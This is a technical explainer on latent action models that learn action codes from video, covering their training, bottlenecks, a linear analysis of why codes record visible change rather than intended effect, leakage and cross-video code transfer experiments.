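# Latent action codes that record visible change rather than intended effect

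## How a latent action code is learned from video

A latent action model is a pair of neural networks that learns from video with no accompanying record of the actions that people or robots took. Given an earlier and a later frame, it produces a short vector or token, called the latent action code or just the code, that stands in for the missing action. Roboticists use codes to teach robots from footage of people, and builders of simulated worlds use them as controls, like the buttons on a game pad.

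The networks compute a latent action code from pictures alone, so at best it describes what changed in front of the camera. Because the code takes the place of an action, readers can mistake it for a record of what the actor did, or even wanted. How much the visible change differs from the action matters to anyone who hopes to oversee a robot by reading its codes.

### Plenty of video, few recorded commands

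A robot learns most directly from examples that pair each camera image with the command that followed it, either a motor instruction or a movement of the hand. People usually make these examples by steering a robot through the task by remote control. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, attribute the bottleneck in robot data to the expert operators, careful curation and repeated calibration this requires. Ordinary video already exists in bulk. Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, report that web collections of images and video exceed the available robot action data by several orders of magnitude. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, trained a latent action model on 23,300 hours of first-person human video and had 250 hours of recordings from their own robot.

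One could instead run a hand tracker over the footage and treat the tracked motion as the command. Xiang and colleagues tried this for comparison, and their robot performed worse when trained on 5,000 hours of video than on 3,000. They tentatively attributed the decline to tracking errors when hands were hidden or the camera moved. A latent action model doesn't need a tracker because it doesn't try to measure the hand.

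### Two networks and one error

Write o for the earlier frame and o′ for the later one. The inverse model receives both frames and outputs the code, z. The forward model receives only the earlier frame and the code, and outputs its prediction of the later frame, ô′. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, give the form that most of these systems share:

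z = inverse(o, o′)

ô′ = forward(o, z)

loss = average of ‖ô′ − o′‖² over all pairs of frames

The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted later frame and the real one, summed over all pixels and averaged over the video collection. Training adjusts the inverse and forward models together to reduce this average. The error passes back from the forward model through the code into the inverse model, so the inverse model learns to put whatever improves the prediction into the code. Some systems compare features from a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels, but the method is otherwise the same.

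The inverse model receives the later frame, so it could copy that frame into the code, and the forward model could copy it out again. The loss would fall to nearly zero, but the code would be useless as an action. Designers therefore add a bottleneck that limits how much information the code can carry. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the best use of this limited capacity is to encode the difference between the frames.

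The simplest bottleneck is a short code, such as the 32 numbers Xiang and colleagues use. Another method adds random noise to the code, with a penalty that stops the network from making the numbers so large that the noise has little effect. A third penalises the code for having many numbers far from zero. Vector quantisation restricts the code to a fixed list of vectors, called the codebook. The system replaces whatever vector the inverse model computes with the nearest entry on the list. With eight entries, a code carries at most three bits.

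The best bottleneck seems to depend on the video. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained on varied internet footage and found that codebooks worked poorly on it. In a clip of a man walking into a room, the noisy and sparse codes let the forward model reconstruct him walking in, though not the exact colour of his shirt. The codebook version produced something closer to a blob. Bu and colleagues worked with robot benchmarks and found that the type of bottleneck mattered less than its strength. On those benchmarks, the codebook worked best when the robot started from unfamiliar positions, and the best overall code length was 32 numbers.

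A bottleneck does not completely prevent the code from copying the later frame. Garrido and colleagues spliced unrelated videos together, so that the scene changed abruptly between two frames. A code holding the entire later frame would have let the forward model predict that frame accurately despite the cut. Instead, the prediction error rose to between 2.0 and 2.5 times its normal level with every bottleneck they tried, which rules out wholesale copying in their models. But a code can still copy part of the later frame, a problem called future leakage. Lee and colleagues tested LAPA, a robot system whose code has only 4,096 possible values, on clips that showed the same motion performed by different robot arms. They gave the inverse model an earlier frame with one arm and a later frame with another, then had the forward model continue from the first arm. The output looked like the second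 arm. Compared with ordinary reconstructions, its match to the frame that should have followed fell by 7.3 decibels on a standard measure of picture similarity, while its match to the swapped-in frame fell by only 1.9. Even a 12-bit code can evidently hold a good deal of information about which robot is in the picture.

### The hope that compression would find the action

The two-network design in its current form goes back to LAPO (Latent Action Policies), which Schmidt and Jiang introduced for video games in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). They hypothesized that heavy compression would push the codes towards the true actions. In a game without randomness, the current screen and the button pressed determine the next screen. The forward model already has the current screen, so the smallest message that lets it predict the next one is which button was pressed.

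The hypothesis held up rather well on sixteen games. Schmidt and Jiang never showed the networks a button press, yet in many of the games the codes fell into clusters that corresponded to the real buttons. The clusters fragmented in games where the screen shows only the area around the player. Each step in those games reveals new scenery that the forward model cannot predict, so the code has to include it. Schmidt and Jiang also noted that when an action takes effect late, the code appears late too, because a policy trained on codes "models the visible effects of an action, not the action itself".

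Even so, when Bu and colleagues compared seven ways of extracting codes, plain LAPO had the highest average success across three simulated robot benchmarks.

### What the codes are for

Latent action codes can serve as labels for training a policy, the network that picks a robot's next command from its camera image and usually a written instruction. *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAPA, which does this in three stages. First, a latent action model assigns each step of the video a code, which is a sequence of four entries from an eight-entry codebook. A large vision-language model then learns to predict that code from the current image and a description of the task. Finally, the developers replace the output layer that produced codes with one that produces robot commands, and fine-tune the model on a small set of demonstrations with recorded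 commands, 150 for each of three real-world tasks. LAPA succeeded 50.1% of the time on average, against 43.9% for OpenVLA, a comparable model pretrained on 970,000 demonstrations with real commands, but LAPA was worse at grasping. When Ye and colleagues trained on human video, they also noticed that changes of camera viewpoint had their own codes.

Xiang and colleagues held the robot data fixed and found that adding 5,000 hours of human video raised success on three real-robot tasks from 55% to 85%. Extra training on the robot data alone gave 53.3%, so longer training does not explain the gain. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials.

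LAPA discards its code layer, which matters for oversight. As the survey *From Video to Control* (2026) points out, the codes have no explicit role once the robot is at work, and there are no codes to read unless someone keeps the inverse model and runs it on the robot's camera feed. Other designs keep the code as an intermediate step between image and command. When only video was available for the middle stage of training, Bu and colleagues found that keeping the code gave a slightly higher average success rate than discarding it (71.1% against 70.0%), so having readable codes need not make a robot perform worse.

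The other main use is to steer a world model, a network that generates what would happen next. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) learned a codebook of eight codes from 30,000 hours of platform-game video. A player supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7, and the model generates the next frame from them. Nobody knows in advance what each number does, but its meaning stays consistent from scene to scene, and Bruce and colleagues compare working it out to learning the buttons on a new controller. *DreamDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robots, using continuous codes as stand-in actions for a world model trained on human video, including a new collection of 44,000 hours.

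Training a decoder to turn codes into real commands requires examples that include both. With LAPO, about 200 labelled steps were enough to train a decoder whose policy beat one that had learned from scratch over four million steps of play. In a simple game, Genie needed as few as 200 expert samples to match a policy trained on the true actions. Adding more labels eventually stopped improving LAPO's decoder, probably because the same code can correspond to different buttons in different situations.

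### From command to picture

Why a code might miss the action is easiest to see by following events in the order in which they happen. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, set them out as a chain:

command and distractors → physical change → visible change

Distractors are things other than the command that cause visible change, such as a passer-by or a shaking camera. If s is the state of the scene, a the command and ξ the distractors, the physical change is Δs = F(s, a, ξ), where F is the physics of the scene. The visible change is Δx = R(s, Δs, ξ), where R describes how the camera turns the scene into an image. ξ also appears in R because a moving camera changes the image even when nothing in the scene moves. A latent action model has access only to Δx, and different causes can produce the same Δx.

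Suppose a hand pushes a cup across a worktop towards a sink. Water spills, and some lands on the floor, outside the frame.

| Part of the event | What it is | Part of the visible change? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm and wrist movement that pushes the cup | Command | Partly: the hand's motion shows, its force does not |
| The cup ends up nearer the sink | Intended effect | Yes |
| Water lands on the worktop | Side effect | Yes |
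| Water lands on the floor | Side effect | No |

The physical effect is everything in the world that the command changed, including the cup's movement and both spills. The forward model has to predict the later frame, so a code reduces the training error if it accounts for the hand, the cup and the wet patch on the worktop. Encoding the water on the floor doesn't reduce the error, because the frame doesn't show it. The training error also doesn't distinguish the cup's movement from the wet patch, although the person intended only the movement. If the code lacks room for every visible change, it records the largest ones, whatever their cause. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model.

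The loss contains two frames, a code, and a prediction, but no term for a goal. If one person spills a cup by accident and another pushes it in exactly the same way to wet the worktop, the frames are identical, so the inverse model computes the same code. Someone reading the code could not tell which spill was intended.

### Scoring a code with a probe

Researchers usually check codes with a probe. They freeze the latent action model, take transitions with known commands, and train a small model, often a single linear layer, to predict the command from the code. They then score it on transitions not used in training. They keep the probe small and the codes frozen because, as *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) states, such a probe cannot recover information that the code lacks.

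The raw score is the average squared error, which depends on the units and on how much the commands vary in the first place. Dividing by the variance of the commands removes both problems:

normalised error = average of ‖â − a‖² ÷ variance of a

R² = 1 − normalised error

Here a is the true command and â is the probe's prediction. If wrist speeds have a variance of 4 and the probe's average squared error is 1, the normalised error is 0.25 and R² is 0.75. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average command every time has an R² of 0. *LeanWAM* (2026) reports an R² of 0.30 for commands decoded from the internal features of a pretrained video model, and 0.66 after the model had trained on robot data.

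A probe's score also needs a baseline, because a scene's appearance often reveals what is about to happen. *UniLAP* (2026) therefore runs the same probe on a random compression of the image features, which contains appearance but no learned action. Only the margin above this baseline counts in the code's favour. Correlation can also mislead in other ways. If hard pushes usually spill water, a probe could predict water on the floor from the code better than chance, even though the camera never recorded the floor.

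A high probe score, even when it is genuine, is limited evidence that a code is good. Bu and colleagues compared probe scores with the success of robots later trained on the codes, and found that probes helped weed out poor models but did not reliably rank good ones. How well the forward model reconstructed the later frame was generally a better guide. Probes also don't show what else a code contains. A probe that reads wrist motion from the pushed-cup code would score just as well if the code also recorded the wet patch and a passer-by. *MVP-LAM* (2026) acknowledges this and adds a probe that predicts codes from commands. Where the command predicts the code poorly, the rest of the code must come from elsewhere in the scene, or from a relationship too complicated for a linear fit.

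## Why the largest visible change wins: a linear model

Deep networks are too complicated for anyone to work out on paper what a latent action model will put in its code. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced both networks with linear ones, which only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. They kept the two frames, the short code and the squared prediction error. In this simpler version, one can calculate exactly why the code records the largest visible changes, and predictability matters as well as size.

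### The model and its solution

The linear model treats a frame as a list of numbers, which could be pixel values or features from a pretrained vision network. It assumes that the later frame is a simple sum:

o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change that the command caused, and ε is every other change, whether it comes from distractors or from noise in the sensor. The command a is a much shorter list than the frame. A fixed matrix X, which is a table of weights, converts the command into its effect on the picture, so q = Xa. The inverse and forward models are:

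z = Co + Do′

ô′ = Ao + Bz

Training can set the weights in A, B, C and D to any values. The only bottleneck is that the code z has far fewer numbers than the frame.

Putting the code into the forward model's equation, and writing o + q + ε in place of o′, gives the prediction error:

o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD)o + (I − BD)(q + ε)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Suppose for now that the earlier frame gives no hint of what is about to change or, more exactly, that o is uncorrelated with q + ε. The average squared error is then the average square of the first term plus that of the second. The matrix A appears only in the first term, so training can choose A = I − BC − BD and make that term zero. This leaves:

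loss = average of ‖(I − BD)(q + ε)‖²

D compresses the total change into the code, and B expands the code back to the size of a frame. The loss is the part of the total change that this reconstruction does not reproduce.

Minimising this loss is an old problem in statistics called principal component analysis. Each pair of frames can be plotted as a point whose position gives the total change between the two. The first principal component is the line through the centre of this cloud of points along which they spread out most. The second is the line at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. Spread is measured by variance, the average squared distance from the centre along the line. A code with k numbers minimises the loss by recording where each point falls along the first k lines, and the loss is then the sum of the variances along all the others.

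The formula contains q and ε only as a sum, so the best code would be the same if the passer-by's walk were labelled the command and the hand's movement the distractor.

### A hand and a curtain

Suppose a fixed camera films a hand moving on a table while a curtain sways independently elsewhere in the picture. The hand's movement has a variance of 1 in one direction, and the curtain's has a variance of 4 in another. A direction here means a pattern of change across the picture, such as the brightening and darkening of pixels when the curtain swings, rather than a direction in the room.

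| What the code records | Error left from the hand | Error left from the curtain | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand only (one number) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Curtain only (one number) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hand and curtain (two numbers) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single number could also blend the two movements, but every blend leaves an error between 1 and 4. The best one-number code therefore records only the curtain's movement. With this code, the forward model accounts for 80% of the variance in the visible change, but a probe predicting the hand's movement from the code would have an R² of 0. Bu and colleagues found reconstruction a fairly good guide to code quality on their robot benchmarks, but here good reconstruction does not ensure that the code records the hand's movement.

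The code switches abruptly from one cause to the other. If the curtain's variance fell from 4 to 0.9, the best one-number code would record only the hand, even though the hand was moving just as before. Putting the camera closer to the hand could have the same effect, because a nearer hand changes more pixels.

A two-number code records both movements, but it doesn't necessarily use the first number for the hand and the second for the curtain. Any reversible mixture of the two movements also gives an error of zero, so the training error can't be used to determine what each number represents.

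### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues checked the algebra by training the linear model on artificial data. Each frame was a list of 128 random numbers and each command a list of eight, with a random matrix turning commands into changes. They fitted three linear probes to the trained model, for the command's effect, the other changes and the earlier frame, and combined the normalised errors into one score:

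score = error for other changes + error for earlier frame − error for command's effect

A code that contains the whole command and nothing else scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

With no other changes in the data, the model reached this score whenever the code had at least eight numbers, as many as the command has. It recovered the command without labels, as Schmidt and Jiang had hoped compression would. Shorter codes kept the strongest components of the command's effect and lost the rest.

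Sensor-like random noise left the score only slightly below the best possible, even when the noise was half as strong as the command's effect. Independent noise adds the same variance in all 128 directions, so it raises the loss without changing which directions have the most variance. The command's effect also stands out because it is concentrated in eight directions, while the noise is spread over all of them.

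The code can capture other movers before the command, because their effects are concentrated too. Zhang and colleagues added a second set of eight random "actions", standing for other people in the scene or a shaking camera, and varied the scale of their effects. At a scale of 0.5, these effects have a quarter of the variance of the command's effects. The code still captured the command first, and the best length was still eight numbers. At a scale of 2.0, the other movers have four times the command's variance, as the curtain does, and the code captured them first. No code length then isolated the command, because a short code leaves it out and a code long enough to include it also includes the other movers. As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest cleaning the training data, for instance by removing clips in which the camera shakes.

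These simulations used data generated from the same equations as the proof. They show that ordinary training finds the solution derived in the proof, but they can't show how closely real video fits the equations.

### Predictable actions drop out

The derivation assumed that the earlier frame gives no hint of what comes next. Most footage breaks this assumption, because people and robots respond to what is in front of them. Recordings of skilled operators steering a robot through a task break it badly. To study this, Zhang and colleagues split the command into two parts:

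a = Πo + r

The matrix Π describes what the actor reliably does when the scene looks like o, and r is the part of the command that varies at random. The later frame becomes:

o′ = (I + XΠ)o + Xr + ε

The predictable part of the command's effect, XΠo, is now just another function of the earlier frame. The forward model already has that frame, so training can adjust A to supply XΠo without any help from the code. The same steps as before then leave:

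loss = average of ‖(I − BD)(Xr + ε)‖²

The full effect of the command, q, no longer appears in the formula. Only its unpredictable part, Xr, still competes with the distractors for capacity in the code.

This can reverse the outcome in the curtain example. Suppose the hand's movement has a variance of 9 and the curtain's has a variance of 4. If the earlier frame doesn't help predict where the hand will go, a one-number code records the hand. But suppose the hand belongs to a practised worker who always reaches straight for the cup, and the positions of hand and cup in the earlier frame account for 90% of the variance in the movement. That leaves a variance of only 0.9 for the code to explain. The curtain's movement is still unpredictable, with a variance of 4, so the code records the curtain. The forward model still puts the hand in nearly the right place, so its predictions wouldn't reveal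 that the code no longer records the hand.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this by mixing a predictable command with a random one in different proportions. The more predictable the mixture, the less information about the command they found in the code. This is a problem for anyone who wants to oversee a robot by reading its codes, because fluent, purposeful behaviour may be recorded less than a slip or a hesitation, which is harder to predict from the earlier frame. The same algebra applies to distractors, so a conveyor belt running at a steady speed should take up little room in a code however much of the picture it fills.

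The result has two qualifications. First, putting the predictable part of an action into the code doesn't reduce the training error, but nothing in training keeps that part out, so some may get in anyway. Second, what counts as predictable depends on the forward model's inputs. Suppose there are two cups on the table and a written instruction decides which one the worker picks up. Anyone who has read the instruction can predict the movement, but the forward model receives only the frame. It can't predict the choice of cup, so recording that choice in the code reduces the error. This may help explain why a policy like LAPA's, which does receive the instruction, can learn something useful from codes.

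Zhang and colleagues advise using data from more random behaviour wherever possible, and suspect that expert recordings alone may not be enough. A laboratory can follow this advice by making its own robot arm move more randomly. This is harder with web video, which mostly shows people acting deliberately.

### Augmentation removes the scene, not the curtain

The linear model has another weakness, which does not show in the scores reported so far. Training requires A to equal I − BC − BD, but many combinations of weights satisfy that equation. The code can contain any amount of the earlier frame, because A can cancel it in the prediction. The same hand movement could then have one code in a kitchen and another in a garage, and "nothing moved" would have no fixed code. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in the simulations above by scoring the forward model's predicted change, ô′ − o,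 translated back into the form of a code, but anyone reading the raw codes would still face it.

Their remedy comes from IGOR, an earlier latent action model for robots. IGOR cuts the same random crop from both frames before they enter the inverse model, and a different shared crop for the forward model's input and target. A code that depended on details of the first crop would be little help in predicting the second. In the linear version, random numbers take the place of crops. Training adds one random list, κ₁, to both frames for the inverse model, and another, κ₂, to both the forward model's input and its target. The loss gains two terms:

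average of ‖B(C + D)κ₁‖² + average of ‖(I − A)κ₂‖²

Setting C = −D and A = I removes both. The code is then:

z = D(o′ − o) = D(q + ε)

The earlier frame cancels out, so the code depends only on the change and is always zero when the scene doesn't change. In the simulation, adding random values with a tenth of the frames' variance greatly improved the score.

But ε remains after augmentation. In the curtain example, it produces a one-number code that records the curtain in the same way in every room. Augmentation makes codes easier to compare between scenes, but it does not separate the command from the distractors.

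In the linear model, strong augmentation should also help with predictable actions. Once augmentation forces A to equal I, the forward model can no longer supply XΠo from the earlier frame, so the code has to carry that part of the action again. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because they simulated predictable behaviour without augmentation. The benefit probably wouldn't carry over to real crops, because a cropped picture usually still shows the hand and the cup, and a deep network can predict the reach from those.

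### A few labels can outweigh the curtain

If a small share of the video comes with recorded commands, these labels can help the model learn the command despite distractors. Zhang and colleagues added a linear layer that predicts the command from the code on the labeled examples, and added its squared error to the training loss. With both this term and augmentation, labels on 1% of the data were enough for the simulated model to learn the command despite strong effects from other movers.

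The curtain example shows why this can work. The hand again has variance 1, the code is again a single number, and the label error now has weight w. A code that records the curtain has a reconstruction error of 1 and predicts the hand no better than guessing the average, so its total loss is 1 + w. A code that records the hand has a total loss of 4, which is lower once w is greater than 3. Whether a few labels are enough must therefore depend on how heavily training weights them as well as on how many there are. The accompanying proof covers only the limit in which the label term outweighs everything else, which Zhang and colleagues call artificial, so the 1% figure rests on simulation.

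Labels also help less when the code is longer. A two-number code that records both the hand and the curtain already reconstructs the frame and predicts every label perfectly, so adding labels does not push training to remove the curtain. Labels can ensure that the code includes the command, but excluding other things requires a tight bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues state their proof that the code will be free of distractors for any code at least as long as the command. This example shows that their conclusion can fail when the code is longer than the command.

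The labels need not come from experts. *CLAM* (2025) uses a small number of labels from random or playful movement, and trains the latent action model jointly with the decoder that turns codes into commands. It reports a two- to threefold improvement in policy performance on simulated control tasks and a real robot arm. Part of that improvement may come from using continuous codes instead of a codebook, so the result doesn't measure the value of the labels alone.

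### How far the result carries over

Changes in real pictures don't always add together as the linear model assumes. When a hand passes in front of a curtain, for example, it hides the curtain. The fixed matrix X also means that a command has the same effect on the picture in every scene, whereas the pixels that change when somebody pushes a cup depend on where the cup is. Deep networks can handle this dependence, and might compactly describe a large movement that a linear model would need many numbers to represent. A curtain that swings as one piece, for instance, may take a deep network very few numbers. Variance measured in pixels is therefore only a rough guide to what a practical model will record first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model differs from practical ones, and offer it as a quick way to test ideas about training.

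The analysis also leaves out codebooks, which many practical systems use. Designers often choose them in the hope of filtering out distractors. *ELA* (2026) describes earlier work as using discrete codes to encourage the model to keep only what matters for the action, though it still lists irrelevant detail in the code as a possible failure. The curtain example gives little support for that hope. Suppose both movements follow a bell curve and the codebook has two entries. Using them for the two sides of the curtain's swing leaves an error of about 2.5, while using them for the two sides of the hand's movement leaves about 4.4, so the code with the lower error again records the curtain. Lee and colleagues found the same failure in a nonlinear model with a codebook, trained on a small grid world. As they made the flickering squares in the bottom row brighter, the codes recorded more of the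 flicker.

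## Moving a code from one video to another

A probe can show that a code contains the wrist's motion, but not what else the code contains. To find out, one can take a code from one video and give it to the forward model together with a frame from another. Whatever the code contains should then appear in the second video's scene. Garrido and colleagues tried this with a model trained on uncurated web video and found that a code mostly describes motion at a place in the picture, whoever or whatever is there. Lee and colleagues tried a variant on robot footage and found that a code can also contain the appearance of the thing that moved.

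### A walking man and a flying ball

Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained their model on a very large collection of YouTube clips, each 16 frames long at four frames per second. A frozen video network called V-JEPA 2 converted each frame into features, and the forward model predicted the next frame's features, rather than its pixels, from the features of all the frames so far. A separate decoder turned the predictions into pictures for people to view. Each code was a list of 128 numbers, which the team limited with added noise, a sparsity penalty or a codebook. They trained several versions with each bottleneck, from very tight to very loose.

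In one transfer, the code came from a clip of a man walking left and the starting frames from a clip of a ball in flight. The ball stopped and began to move left, but this depended on the bottleneck. With the tightest bottlenecks, it continued on its old path. With looser ones it slowed down, and with still looser ones it followed the man's motion in a straight line.

In another transfer, the target scene had two people, and only the person nearest to where the man had been walking in the source clip began to move. When the source clip showed two people each raising their right arm and the target scene had only one person, that person raised both arms. A person standing further along the walking man's path didn't start walking until the man in the source clip had reached the same part of the picture.

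The training error explains most of this. The forward model already has the frame, so the code only has to specify which part of the picture moves and how. A position and a direction are enough, and identifying the walker as well would use up capacity without improving the prediction. Garrido and colleagues add that web videos, unlike recordings of a single robot, have no body in common, so the camera's view is the only reference they share. In the linear model, a code that depends only on the change between frames adds exactly the same pattern, in the same place, to any frame.

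The man may have been walking towards a door or away from a dog, and the ball had no goal at all. Someone with only the code could not distinguish these cases, or even tell whether a person was involved.

Some evidence suggests that the codes distinguish people from their surroundings. When Garrido and colleagues applied the code from a clip of someone entering a room to a scene where another person already stood, the person already there often started moving too, or vanished. If the source clip also showed someone standing still, the person in the target scene stayed still. They take this to mean that the codes affect people and background differently, but it might be another effect of position if the two bystanders stood in roughly the same spot.

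The forward model contributes a good deal to what appears in the prediction. Another version, trained only on DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, was given the clip of a person entering a room and predicted a robot arm entering instead. The code evidently recorded that something entered, and the forward model filled in the only moving thing in its training data. A picture decoded from a code can therefore show details that the code doesn't contain.

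### Inferring the code a second time

A few striking transfers could be lucky choices, so Garrido and colleagues also ran a round trip on random videos. They applied a code from video A to an unrelated video B, used the inverse model to infer a new code from the result, and applied that new code to A. If both transfers preserve the motion, the prediction for A should be almost as good as with the original code. They measured the error with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people, where 0 means identical.

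Transferring the codes raised the error by 3% to 34% on clips of human activities and by 3% to 22% on navigation footage. The error rose more for loose codes than for tight ones, but loose codes started from much better predictions. On the activity clips, the error for the loosest noisy codes rose from 0.20 to 0.26, which was still lower than the error for the tightest noisy codes before any transfer (0.30).

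The codebooks lost the least, 3% to 7%, but a small loss does not by itself show that a code transfers well. A code with no effect on the prediction would lose nothing in the round trip, and the codebook models predicted little better than a model with no code. Garrido and colleagues say that the size of these gaps is hard to interpret on random videos, and they use the gaps mainly to rank models.

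Amarnath (2026), in *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models*, raises a further objection. Recovering a code from the generated video does not show that the new body performed the motion in its own way. A ball that slides left has the man's direction but none of his walking. To separate the two, Amarnath trained latent action models on animated characters with very different bodies and scored each transfer like this:

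score = (error with wrong codes − error with transferred code) ÷ (error with wrong codes − error with the target's own code)

The wrong codes come from the same source character performing other actions. A score of 1 means the transferred code predicts the target as well as the target's own code does, and 0 means it predicts no better than the wrong codes. With errors of 0.020 for the wrong codes, 0.014 for the transferred code and 0.010 for the target's own code, the score is 0.6.

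With a fixed camera, just sliding the target across the screen as far as the source had moved scored 0.71, as high as most of the trained models. Amarnath then made the camera follow the body, so that the score depended on how the body itself moved. With this camera, the best model scored 0.46 on a family of animals it had not been trained on, and 0.20 on humans. Mismatched timing may explain part of the drop, since one animal could be taking off while another was landing.

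The codes did retain the kind of action. On unseen animal families, a linear probe identified which of six actions a code came from with 66% to 86% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. So a code can contain more information about an action than the forward model can reproduce on a new body.

Newer systems transfer more convincingly. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one pretrained video generator as both inverse and forward model. Its codes transfer a motion to a different robot or scene, or from a human hand to a robot. The codes are also far larger than in earlier systems, with 32 tokens of 128 numbers for each clip. Training pairs each clip with a retimed copy that starts from the same frame but then pauses, changes speed or runs backwards. Only the code specifies which version to produce, so the generator has to use it.

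However, retiming a clip retimes everything in it, so this method doesn't favour a hand's movement over a passer-by's. Li and colleagues favour the arm's movement in another way, by training the codes to predict recorded arm motion on two of their 46 data sources. Their demonstrations start from edited first frames, and the editing probably leaves the arm where it was. If so, the demonstrations don't test whether the codes still depend on position.

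### Planning with codes that name no actor

Such codes can still control a robot if something else supplies the missing information. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network, the controller, to convert a robot arm's real commands into codes. Their first version received only the command, and the arm in the predicted video stayed still. The same command may move the arm left in one camera's picture and right in another's, so the training data could pair one command with conflicting codes. Training minimised the squared distance to those codes, which is smallest at their average, and here the average presumably produced no movement.

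Once the controller also received the features of the previous frame, the predicted arm followed the real one. When the arm was out of the frame, no command had any effect. A person working in the other direction, from a robot's code to its command, also needs the frame, or at least the camera's position, because the code alone doesn't determine the command.

The team then used the controller for planning. Given the current image and an image of the goal, the planner sampled 300 sequences of three commands and kept the ten whose predicted outcomes were closest to the goal. It sampled again around those ten, for 15 rounds in all. The score was the difference between the arm's total planned movement and its total movement in the recording.

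The best codes, which had a loose noise bottleneck, missed by 10 centimetres on average, while those with the tightest noise bottleneck missed by 49. Among models trained with real commands, the comparable V-JEPA 2-AC missed by 15 centimetres and the best missed by 5. Adding robot footage without commands to the latent action model's training reduced its best error to 6 centimetres. In a navigation test, codes learned from web video beat NoMaD, a navigation policy, but not a world model trained on real actions.

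These results show that a code learned from YouTube can be useful in practice. But the task is to move an arm to a position, which a code relative to the camera describes well. The experimenters supply the goal as an image, so the code doesn't need to represent a goal.

### The swapped robot arm

Lee and colleagues used the swapped robot arms described earlier to test whether the code recorded appearance. LAPA's output resembled the substitute arm from the later frame. The recordings came from OXE-AugE, a dataset that adds simulated arms of other kinds to real robot footage, so the motion was the same and only the robot differed.

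Lee and colleagues measured similarity in decibels, which for pictures means:

similarity = 10 × log₁₀(largest possible squared error ÷ average squared error)

A loss of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error, and a loss of 3 means about double. Compared with an ordinary reconstruction of the same arm, the output therefore has 5.4 times the squared error against the true next frame (a loss of 7.3 decibels) and 1.5 times against the substitute's frame (a loss of 1.9 decibels).

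The two figures have different baselines because LAPA reconstructed the substitute 1.4 decibels less well to begin with. On a common scale, the output was 7.3 − 1.9 − 1.4 = 4.0 decibels closer to the substitute's frame than to the true one, so its squared error was about 2.5 times as large against the true frame as against the substitute's.

### Why the best linear code always leaks

Lee and colleagues also proved that the linear model cannot entirely avoid leakage. The symbol ξ′ stands for the state of the distractors in the later frame, such as the curtain's new position. If ξ′ varies unpredictably and this variation reaches every direction of the picture, then any weights that minimise the training error produce a code that depends on ξ′.

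The proof is by contradiction. The prediction is Ao + Bz, so the code z can change it only in the directions that B can produce. Let Π be the projection onto those directions. After this projection, the later frame varies with ξ′ but the prediction does not, because by assumption neither o nor z depends on ξ′. The error is therefore at least the variance that ξ′ causes in those directions.

Now leave A and B alone and change only the inverse model's weights, so that:

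Bz = Π(o′ − Ao)

The inverse model can do this because it receives o′. The prediction now matches the later frame exactly in the directions that B controls, and the error in all other directions is unchanged. The total error has fallen, so the original weights were not the best.

"Leakage" here means any trace in the code of what the distractors did, such as the curtain's swing. The principal-component result already suggests that this will happen. The proposition doesn't quantify the leakage, but simulations with the linear model give some idea of its effect. As the distractors changed more often, more of the code's variation came from them, and a probe read the command less accurately.

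The proposition fits the swapped arm less well. No arm turns into a different arm between two frames of a real clip, so storing an arm's appearance in the code never reduces the training error. But the equation in the proof suggests why the substitute arm appeared anyway. In the directions that B controls, the prediction equals whatever later frame the inverse model received. If that frame contains a different arm, the swap is part of the visible change, and a code that records visible change will include it.

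The swap test shows that LAPA's code can carry an arm's appearance and that training did not teach the model to leave it out. The test does not measure how much appearance the code carries in ordinary clips, where the arm stays the same.

### Scene cuts and partial copies

Garrido and colleagues found no wholesale copying in the scene-cut test, which seems to conflict with the swap test result. Both results can be true because the tests would require different amounts of copying. At a cut, the code would have to supply an entire new scene, while in the swap test the background is the same in both frames and the code has to supply only the arm.

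Their own figures also suggest partial copying. At a cut, the error rose from 0.33 to 0.69 for the tightest noisy codes and from 0.21 to 0.54 for the loosest. The loosest codes had the bigger proportional rise (2.5 times against 2.1) but still ended with the smaller error, which suggests that they carried more of the new scene. The decoded pictures are consistent with this, showing a very poor version of the scene after the cut that improves as the bottleneck loosens.

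The models also differ. LAPA predicts pixels and learned from robot recordings that show the same few arms repeatedly, so a few codebook entries might be enough to distinguish them. Web video contains far too many scenes for that, and Garrido and colleagues suspect that this variety made copying harder to learn. V-JEPA 2's features probably also discard some of the detail that a pixel model must reproduce. Neither team ran the other's test on its own model, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

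A scene cut, like a swapped arm, is an unnatural input. Garrido and colleagues note that encoding the next frame is the only way to predict across a cut, so even a model that encodes the next frame at a cut might behave differently on ordinary video. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by moving codes only between ordinary transitions that share the same real command. Its leakage score compares the error after such a move with the error in the code's original scene. A code that works equally well everywhere scores 0, and one that just stores the later frame scores 1.

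In four video games, LAPO's codes scored between 0.35 and 0.68. CoMo, a system with continuous codes, scored between 0.44 and 0.86. Leakage evidently varies in degree. But some of it may not be copied appearance. If a player presses "left" against a wall, the code records that nothing moved, so it will give a wrong prediction when applied where the player can move left.

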